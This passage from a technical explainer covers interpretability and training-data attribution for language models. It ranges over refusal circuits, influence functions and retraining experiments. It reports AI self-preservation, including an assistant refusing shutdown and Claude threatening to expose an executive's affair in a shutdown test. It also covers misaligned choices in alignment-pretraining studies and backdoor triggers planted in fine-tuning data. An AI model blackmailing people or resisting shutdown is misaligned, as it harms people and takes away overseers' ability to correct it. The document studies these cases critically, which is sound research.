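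One circuit affects whether the model answers a question about a person or declines. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. The circuit works roughly like this:

1. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question.
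2. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers.
3. These features suppress the ones for being unable to answer, so the model gives an answer.
4. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate them, and the model declines.

When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model made up the answer that he played chess. This is a strong result because the hypothesis predicted this kind of error, whereas damage to the network could more easily have produced nonsense.

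The same circuit can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to block the refusal, even though the model did not have the specific fact. Suppressing the known-answer features made the model more likely to decline to answer.

The bound of Kalai and colleagues links a purely pretrained model's errors to facts that the training text mentions once. The circuit helps explain when an assistant that can decline will answer anyway. It implies that the frequency of the name and the frequency of the fact have different effects. An assistant should mostly decline when both are rare, and should invent answers most often when the name is familiar but the fact is not. A researcher could test this by choosing facts that the training text mentions equally often,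 half about famous people and half about obscure ones.

The two accounts also suggest different fixes. Training on more text about obscure facts would leave fewer gaps in the model's knowledge. Making the model refuse when it cannot recall the particular fact, rather than when it does not recognise the name, would reduce invented answers even if the gaps remained.

The evidence comes from a few prompts and one model. Anthropic reported that its methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so other invented answers may have different causes. It is also unclear which stage of training produced each part of the circuit. Pretraining alone does little to make a model decline to answer by default, so that part probably comes from post-training. The features for familiar names may well come from pretraining, because they help to predict ordinary text. Interventions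 on the finished assistant can't settle this, but comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training could.

### Labels, steering strength and baselines

In all three cases, researchers labelled patterns of numbers with words, and those labels can be misleading. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists three labels that different language models wrote for the same feature in a Llama model that had only been pretrained. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to emojis and their usage". Claude Sonnet 4.5 described text that discusses how emojis are used or implemented, and GPT-5 also included smiley faces and emoji-related parts of interfaces.

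These labels imply different patterns of activation. A feature for discussions of emojis need not be active on an emoji itself, and it would not be the feature to subtract in the seahorse experiment. Researchers can test the labels by measuring the feature on new texts that each fit only one label, such as a message ending in a fish emoji or a technical note about character codes. The texts should include cases where the feature ought to be weak, because a label based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can be much too narrow. Transluce's verse neurons could also be mislabelled.

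Steering has a different problem, which is that almost any direction will change the output if *α* is large enough, and the text may become repetitive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, steered a model with a preference for cats and got a reply that began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee". They used a language model to judge whether steered answers were coherent, and searched for the largest *α* that kept them coherent.

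The output must at least stay coherent. A researcher should also try several strengths, because a behaviour that grows steadily with *α* is more convincing than one that appears only just before the text becomes incoherent. Tests on unrelated tasks can show whether the model has become worse at everything. If ablating the lateness feature stopped refund promises but also left the firm's assistant unable to answer questions about opening hours, the missing promises would be weak evidence that the feature specifically drives them.

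Researchers also need to know what altering some other feature would have done. The usual baseline is a random direction, but Minder and colleagues point out that this can be too weak. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and the later layers may hardly respond to a direction picked at random, so almost any real feature will look important by comparison. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between the activations at two random places in ordinary chat text, which is just as arbitrary but probably lies among the directions that the network uses. They averaged the effects of 64 such differences.

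Methods for reading internal representations also need baselines. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested a newer relative of the logit lens and found that a lens can score well by predicting common tokens, such as commas and spaces. One version appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but its top choice across all prompts was always one of the same nine filler tokens. Applying the lens to unrelated prompts would reveal this problem, because tokens that come up regardless of the prompt aren't evidence about any specific one.

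### Where a feature came from

Suppose the firm's lateness feature passes every test. It is active on late parcels however customers describe them, and ablating it stops the refund promises, while a well-chosen baseline does not. The feature may still have come from the firm's own conversations, from the post-training that produced the original assistant, or from pretraining, since people often write about lateness. Ablation would give the same result in all three cases.

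If the base model already has the feature but doesn't promise refunds, fine-tuning probably created the link between lateness and refunds and left the feature itself mostly unchanged. Retraining with different conversations would then probably remove the link but not the feature.

Minder and colleagues made such a comparison without first choosing a feature. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated

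*δ* = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(base)

at a middle layer, averaging the result separately for each of the first five tokens. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average difference to carry little meaning. To read it, they used the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat a word. The model then tends to "repeat" whatever the inserted numbers represent. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference.

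The subject of the fine-tuning data was often obvious. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Steering a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cake when the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The fondness for cats showed up too, although that model had learned it only from lists of numbers.

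Readers can easily see what they expect in such lists, so Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned, without telling it anything about the fine-tuning data. They compared this agent with others that could only question the models. The comparison covered 33 fine-tuned models, and a second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

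| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent given the differences but no questions did much better than one given 50 questions but no differences. The low figures in the last column show that the differences reveal the topic more readily than the details.

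To test whether the difference affected the output, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ* with the matching part from the base model. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, but the Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting ordinary web text. The web-text result for Gemma was unclear because even the baseline differences had noticeable effects. Minder and colleagues interpret the difference as overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a network can lower its loss by encoding "cake" all the time, even when the text is about something else.

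If narrow data cause the trace, more varied data should weaken it, and they did. The researchers added web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents and repeated the training. One piece of web text for every ten documents made the trace much fainter, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. Together with the patching, which changed the activations rather than the data, this experiment supports the explanation that narrow data produce a constant internal signal that affects the model's predictions. However, adding web text also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, most noticeably in the Llama model.

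Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left little or no trace in the activation differences, so this method may be of little help with habits like the goblins, which arose during post-training on many tasks at once. Even after narrow fine-tuning, a behaviour can stay hidden on neutral text. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the logit lens to the activation differences of a model whose trained behaviour involved fish and poison. On text related to the task, 10 of the top 100 tokens concerned these subjects, but on neutral text none did. The first result shows that the lens was working, so the second suggests that the behaviour was confined to text related to the task. Without the first result, a researcher might have concluded that the lens had failed or that the model had learned nothing unusual.

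Finding the topic of the fine-tuning data also doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Knowing that the topic is "stocks", for example, doesn't explain why training on risky financial advice can make a model misbehave on other subjects. Some researchers attribute this effect to persona features. And because *δ* reflects the combined effect of the whole dataset, it can't be used to identify which of 40,000 documents taught a model a particular false fact.

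## Tracing outputs and features to training examples

Researchers use training data attribution to find the individual documents behind a behaviour. The method ranks training examples by how much each contributed to one output or one component of the network.

### Searching for the exact words

The simplest approach is to look up the model's output in the training text. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. From each point in the output, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training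 text, then discards runs that are part of a longer one. In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, one of the matches was "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

A long match between an output and a training document is good evidence of memorisation, but a short one may occur in thousands of documents, so removing any one of them would change nothing. Text search also misses documents that taught the model the same thing in different words. If the mail-order firm searched for its assistant's refund promise, it would find every conversation in which staff used that wording, including those about broken goods, but it would not learn why the assistant made the promise when a parcel was missing.

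### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, and they don't depend on matching words. Let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on example *z* for a model with weights *θ*, and let *J*(*θ*) be the average loss over all *N* training examples. Assume training has found the weights *θ*₀ that minimise *J*.

1. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇*J*(*θ*₀) = 0. Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight.
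2. If example *z* gets a small extra weight *ε*, the new minimum satisfies ∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0.
3. Near the old minimum, the gradient of *J* is roughly proportional to the distance moved, so ∇*J*(*θ*) ≈ *H*(*θ* − *θ*₀). *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *J*. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes, so the Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves.
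4. Combining these and solving for the change in the weights gives

   *θ* − *θ*₀ ≈ −*ε* *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*₀).

Removing an example that is already in the data corresponds to *ε* = −1/*N*. To estimate the effect on some quantity *f*, such as the log probability of a particular answer, one multiplies by the gradient of *f*:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*₀)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*₀).

An example therefore has a large influence on *f* if fitting it moves the weights in a direction that changes *f* and that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

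### A worked example with three points

Suppose the model is the line *y* = *θx* and the data are the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). If the loss on each point is ½(*y* − *θx*)², the best fit is

*θ* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = 15/6 = 2.5.

The Hessian is the average of *x*², which is 6/3 = 2. The gradient of the loss at (2, 6) is −*x*(*y* − *θx*) = −2 × (6 − 5) = −2. With *ε* = −1/3, the formula gives a change of −(−1/3) × ½ × (−2) = −1/3, so the estimate for *θ* without the third point is about 2.17. But refitting the line to the other two points gives 3/2 = 1.5.

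| Point removed | Influence estimate of *θ* | *θ* after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.75 | 2.80 |
| (1, 2) | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| (2, 6) | 2.17 | 1.50 |

The estimate for the third point is poor because the Hessian still includes that point. The third point contributes 4 of the 6 in Σ*x*², so the remaining points constrain the line much less. The formula divides the third point's pull of 2 by 6, when it should divide by the remaining 2. For any line like this, the true change is the estimated change divided by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the removed point's share of Σ*x*². Here *s* = 2/3, so the true change is three times the estimate.

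A single example is usually a tiny share of a large dataset. With 1,000 copies of each of the first two points, the estimated change from removing the third would be only 0.2 per cent too small. The error returns if an investigator removes many similar documents at once, and the influences of single examples need not add up to the effect of removing them together. Even in the three-point case, the estimates rank the points correctly. That ranking may be enough for deciding which documents to read first, but not for predicting the effect of deleting them.

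### Approximations for large models

The derivation's assumptions do not hold for language models. Developers rarely train them to a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace *H* with *G* + *λI*, where *G* is a related measure of curvature that is never negative and *λ* is a small positive constant that guarantees an inverse.

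This also changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) that it approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one more copy of an example, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or its weights. A data explanation, by contrast, is a claim about what a different training run would have produced. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit, where a small early difference may have large consequences.

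The size of the matrix is another obstacle. For a model with 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has four million weights, so its part of the matrix has 16 trillion entries. A simpler method, K-FAC, replaces this part with two small tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together (one million entries) and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together (16 million). Inverting the two tables separately takes far less computation, but K-FAC has to assume that the inputs and the gradients are independent. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which makes the approximation more accurate.

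Calculating gradients for all the training examples in the pretraining text would still take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive program would repeat the work for every output under investigation. One shortcut is to examine only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the output, but this could discard passages that are related in meaning and not in wording. Grosse and colleagues therefore also compressed the gradients of many outputs so that they could score passages against all of them in a single pass through a larger, unfiltered sample.

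### Influential examples as models grow

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had reached only about 300 million. They examined one response in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the response but had little connection to its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the response. They included a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

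The pattern extended across languages. In Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English passages influenced the model's response. The influence was considerably stronger in the larger models. This is some of the better evidence that what a network learns from a text becomes less tied to its wording as the network grows. The same method could help explain the firm's refund promises. If the assistant is the phrase model, the most influential conversations should contain "still hasn't arrived". If it is the lateness model, they should include conversations about late parcels that customers described in other ways.

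The larger models were still sensitive to word order. A passage noticeably influenced the output only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A text that mentions the first president only after naming George Washington would do little to help a model complete "The first President of the United States was". A small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed nearly enough to explain a typical sentence, so the models were not simply reciting a few documents.

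The shutdown example is weaker evidence about why the assistant answered as it did. The answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on the pretrained model, so no post-training example could appear in the list. They also searched only part of the pretraining text and considered only some of the network's weights. The science-fiction scene may help explain why a pretrained model could produce such an answer, but post-training may still have made the assistant likely to give it.

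### Similar examples and responsible examples

When reading a list of influential passages, it is easy to notice only the ones that make sense. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-ranking examples have the relevant property. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or stated a particular fact. They then selected the cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

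The share of relevant examples in the top ten varied a lot. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent contained the construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent in one body of text and 26 per cent in another. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations tested, and leaving out the curvature gave the worst results.

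For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of the top examples were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the researchers rescaled the gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

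An example can help a model learn a property without containing it, so these may not be false alarms. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself", since both link a boy to a masculine word. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which removing influential sentences of this indirect kind reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Filtering also had surprisingly little effect on the Wikipedia facts: removing the sentences that joined the two names, along with many that mentioned only one, reduced accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. A model can evidently often get a fact right without the sentences that state it, whether by guessing well or piecing it together from related text.

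Comparing an output with an alternative helps narrow the search. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one, and this comparison was essential for reflexives. The firm could look for conversations that favour "we'll refund you" over "may I have your order number?" This should remove many conversations that only teach the assistant to be polite to customers. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures influence on an internal direction that represents the trait, instead of on one output. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this finds the relevant examples more directly than the standard method, which tends to return examples related to generic concepts in the question. Researchers have used this general kind of attribution to connect persona features to web documents.

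### Tracing through activations instead of weights

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present representation gradient tracing, a method that does not use the Hessian. It describes each example by two vectors from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which describes how those activations would have to change to make the answer more likely. The method joins the two vectors and scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its combined vector and that of the faulty output. A score of 1 means that the combined vectors point in the same direction.

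Li and colleagues planted faulty examples in the fine-tuning data of three assistants with seven or eight billion parameters. Some were harmful answers. Others began with the trigger "TY", which switched the model to a different kind of answer. Two other sets taught the model to confuse silver with sodium or Canada with Korea. The table gives the share of the 100 highest-ranked examples that were planted, as a range across the three models.

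| Planted examples | Share of all data | Representation gradients | Influence function | Best other gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 98–100% | 6–23% | 43–56% |
| Trigger "TY" | 5% | 99.9–100% | 3–5% | 5–10% |
| Silver as sodium | 10% | 94–98% | 35–43% | 39–53% |
| Canada as Korea | 10% | 88–92% | 28–39% | 34–45% |

The method also took only 0.37 hours on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with about 20 hours for the influence function. It still worked on a model ten times as large, where the influence function ran out of memory.

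The planted examples as a group caused the faults, since models fine-tuned without them never confused silver with sodium and those fine-tuned with them did so in at least 80 per cent of tests. But the ranking itself measures similarity. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a method ranks known supporting examples first from tests of whether it predicts the outputs of retrained models. Li and colleagues ran only the first kind. They also did not compare their method with plain text search, which would presumably have found "TY" in seconds. A harder test would add questions about silver with correct answers. These resemble the faulty examples but should make the mistake less likely, so a method that ranked them just as highly would be responding to the shared topic rather than to what caused the mistake.

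### Tracing an internal component

The quantity *f* in the influence formula doesn't have to be an output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces it with a measure of how well one internal component does its job:

influence of *z* on the component = −∇*f*(*θ*ₛ)ᵀ *H*ₛ⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *θ*ₛ stands for the weights of that component alone, and the formula uses only the gradients and curvature for those weights.

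The main experiments concern induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "parcel 4417" has appeared and "parcel" comes up again, an induction head makes "4417" more likely. These heads tend to form rather suddenly in training. To measure one, the researchers gave the model repeated strings of random tokens and calculated how much the head directly raised the score of the correct next token. Because the tokens were random, the result is unlikely to reflect knowledge of particular phrases.

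The researchers worked with four models from the open Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. For each, they scored all the training text from the period in which the head formed, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then retrained the models through that period with the same data order and random seeds, changing only how they treated the most influential samples, at most about a tenth of the total. In the deletion runs, those samples stayed in the sequence but did not update the weights. In the other runs, the researchers inserted extra copies of them.

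Deleting the samples delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had hardly any effect. The same held for previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible list of examples, because the scores correctly predicted the effects of changing the data.

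Many of the influential samples were repetitive LaTeX, XML (a format for structured data) or database entries, and some were meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. To test whether the repetition itself mattered, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate artificial text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of the four models by 10 to 16 per cent. Patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model even helped the largest model more than its own patterns did.

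The effects were also fairly specific to induction heads. Samples chosen for one induction head affected others too, but their estimated influence on most other kinds of head was about ten times smaller. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a long text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, although the researchers accept that some other effect of the data might explain part of this.

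### What convergence implies about blame

The models nevertheless all reached similar induction scores in the end. Deleting or duplicating the samples changed when the heads formed but had little effect on whether they formed. In another run, the researchers randomly prevented 95 per cent of the samples in the critical period from updating the weights, and the induction score still rose noticeably. Influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked as substitutes for those from the critical period.

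The model would have developed induction heads without any particular XML file, or even without the whole top tenth, so no single file can be credited with them. Some documents will always rank at the top, even when none of them is necessary. The researchers call the formation of the heads a "collective property" of the training text. Copying from earlier in a passage helps to predict nearly any kind of text, so almost every document contributes a little to forming the heads.

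Even the head being traced may be replaceable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head lost its induction behaviour during an intervention, and other heads seemed to take over. Someone who traced the data for that head alone could have predicted its decline but wrongly concluded that the model could no longer do induction.

Despite this convergence, some behaviours do depend on particular documents. In the case of Tülu 3, models trained without "I hope it is correct" in their examples never used the phrase, so the examples containing it were necessary for the habit. Induction heads are useful on almost all text, whereas a verbal tic helps a model match only the few examples that contain it. The smaller the part of the training data that a behaviour helps to fit, the more sense it makes to look for particular documents behind it. The Pythia experiment also doesn't establish whether repetition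 itself is necessary, because the remaining 90 per cent of the text and all the text after the critical period still contained plenty of it.

### Tracing refusals to training pairs

Tracing the data behind a component works only if someone has already found the component. For refusals, the full circuit is unknown. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore built a simple formula to stand in for it. They took 75 sparse autoencoder features from a small Llama assistant and calculated how best to predict the log probability of "I can't" from a weighted sum of their strengths. If *X* holds the feature strengths for several thousand prompts and *Y* the log probabilities, the feature weights are

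*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *λ* discourages large weights. They then simulated one step of training on each of 200 prompts with answers, half of them refusals of harmful requests, and estimated how *W* would change. The change can come about because the model now represents the prompts differently, which alters *X*, or because it refuses more or less often, which alters *Y*.

Some of the effects were unexpected. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. But it also strengthened refusal's link to a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened its link to one for copyright permission. In another pair, a refusal to answer a sexual question mainly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information, which might teach the model to be unhelpful in general.

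Habibi and colleagues removed pairs that seemed to affect the wrong features and fine-tuned the model again. A language model judged the fine-tuned model's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and refusal rates they report.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 85.0% | 74% | 4% |
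| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 38% |
| Pairs removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 36% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 28% |

The improvement of 4.5 percentage points over the full set amounts to nine requests, and it came mostly from human judgement about which of the flagged pairs to remove. Each condition had only one training run, and none removed pairs at random for comparison. The remaining sets differed in size and balance, so simply having fewer refusals in the data might explain much of the gain.

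The formula is also a rough model of refusal. It classified between 64 and 70 per cent of new prompts correctly. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts it scored 69.6 per cent, barely better than the 68.0 per cent achieved by always giving the more common answer. Training pairs that influence the formula may therefore not influence the assistant. The method seems useful for choosing which pairs a person should look at, but there is still little evidence that it finds the ones responsible.

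### Using the estimates in practice

Validation remains the main difficulty for all these methods. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of actually removing or reweighting examples. The Pythia result is an encouraging exception, but the models were tiny by current standards. For models with one and seven billion parameters, the same researchers inspected the top samples but did not retrain. Tracing one component took 11.6 hours on a single processor for the smallest Pythia model and 384 hours for the seven-billion-parameter model. Retraining to check the result would take far more computation.

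*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that had the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show a model next, and that the distinctive value of attribution is in explanation. For instance, deleting the repetitive LaTeX would have been a poor way to prevent induction heads, even though the LaTeX was correctly ranked as influential.

Researchers without access to a company's training text can study an open model instead. Patterns from the smallest Pythia model also worked on the largest, which suggests that an open model may be adequate for studying simple mechanisms. This approach is riskier for behaviours like refusing to be shut down, for which Grosse and colleagues found quite different influential passages in small and large models. Searching only a sample of the training text has a similar weakness, since the sample may not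 include the most influential document.

OpenAI has the data to trace its models' mentions of goblins to training examples, but reinforcement learning would complicate the calculation. The standard formula assumes a fixed set of training examples, but in reinforcement learning the examples change as the model does. If an early answer mentioning goblins made later mentions more likely, its influence would include its effect on the answers the model went on to generate. An estimate based only on the final model and a saved list of answers would miss that effect.

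## Retraining with suspected data removed or added

Influence functions predict how a model would change if its training data changed. In counterfactual retraining, a researcher tests this by altering the data, training again and comparing the resulting models. This is the most direct test of a data explanation, but altering a dataset usually changes several things at once, so the researcher has to choose the comparisons carefully.

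### Designing the comparison

Suppose the mail-order firm fine-tuned its assistant on 10,000 conversations and suspects 400 in which a customer wrote "still hasn't arrived" and got a refund. Deleting them would also make the dataset smaller and refunds of every kind rarer, and either change might reduce refund promises. The firm can keep the size fixed by replacing each conversation it removes with a new one on another subject. It then needs these datasets:

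| Conversations replaced | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| The 400 suspected ones | Tests the explanation |
| 400 chosen at random | Shows the effect of replacing any 400 |
| 400 refunds for broken goods | Shows the effect of having fewer refunds |

If promises about late parcels fall only when the suspected conversations are missing, the firm has good evidence against those conversations.

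Each dataset also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Ten thousand test answers from one model measure precisely how often that model shows the behaviour, but they are only one observation of the data's effect. If altering the data had no effect, the altered dataset would still give the lower rate half the time with one run per dataset. With three runs per dataset, all three altered runs would fall below all three baseline runs by chance only one time in 20.

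If the suspected text belongs to pretraining, every model should go through the same post-training afterwards, which may erase a difference or even reverse it. The tests should include prompts that resemble the training data as well as ordinary ones. They may also need to sample many answers. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* describes a model that was fine-tuned on data containing 5 per cent bad medical advice and gave only about one harmful answer in 10,000. At that rate, by the rule of three, a test would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one harmful one.

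### Pretraining on text about good and bad AI

Web text contains many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn that AIs behave this way and do the same when a prompt calls it an AI, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text.

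The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the web text, and repeated remaining text to keep the total the same. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly when facing high-stakes choices, and the other's showed them behaving well.

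Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions but not those in the 1,503 held-out questions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained columns show results without a system prompt.

| Text about AI | Pretrained, main | Pretrained, held-out | Post-trained, main | Post-trained, held-out |
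|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The best comparison is between the two models with added documents, because both had the same amount of invented text about the same situations. The difference of 42 percentage points between them is strong evidence that how pretraining text portrays AI can affect such choices. The difference also appeared on the held-out questions, so the models had not just memorised answers.

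The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse is weaker. Tice and colleagues filtered out neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the unfavourable kind, and they did not train a comparison model with a random 9 per cent of its text removed. Adding bad examples made little difference to results on the main questions and none on the held-out ones. They had the budget for only one training run per condition, so their error bars cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

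A habit of choosing by position could also distort the rates. They put every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 per cent. For most prompts, the pretrained models picked the first option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and the model with unchanged text had the strongest bias. If position decided a fifth of its answers, which would produce a 60 per cent preference for the first option, a true rate of 31 per cent would appear as

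0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 50 = 34.8 per cent.

A bias of that size would explain less than 4 of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered models.

All the models had the same post-training, which consisted of about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. Most of the benefit of the good examples remained afterwards. The benefit of filtering shrank to 4 points with no system prompt but was still 10 points with the prompt "You are an AI assistant." The model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the one trained on unchanged text. But when the bad examples came only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, 46 per cent of the post-trained model's choices on the main questions were misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they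 did not test this.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic later wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". News outlets repeated this explanation, as in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

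The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It considers three explanations: that training meant to make Claude harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail, that another part of post-training had encouraged it, or that post-training had not covered such situations and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the third is largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's harmlessness training was ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own with software tools. They mention science fiction only as the most likely source of what Claude had learned about AIs.

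In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs made misbehaviour rarer, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, together with documents about the constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

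This is good evidence that text about AI can change how Claude behaves in the test. It doesn't establish that text about evil AI caused the blackmail, because no model in the account had that text removed. Training can fix a behaviour without reversing its cause. In the same project, 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and nobody thinks a shortage of such advice on the web explains the blackmail. The experiment with the first set of stories also lacked a control with neutral stories, because its comparison model had no extra documents.

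The case against the other two explanations also has a gap. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the added documents. But that run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show whether rewards for coding or other skills had encouraged Claude 4 to pursue its goals by any means. Repeating Claude 4's post-training with and without the tasks that reward those skills would be a better test.

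Another possible cause is the test itself. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle. In one run, it reasoned that blackmailing Kyle, a character in the scenario, was the solution. Training on stories about evil AI or on puzzles might contribute to Gemini treating the scenario this way.

Tice and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the missing removal experiment, and their result makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. However, their models were far smaller than Claude and chose between two written options. Fiction about good AIs also helped these models little, though it helped Claude, so the two kinds of model may not learn the same thing from a story.

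### Flawed examples that need clean ones

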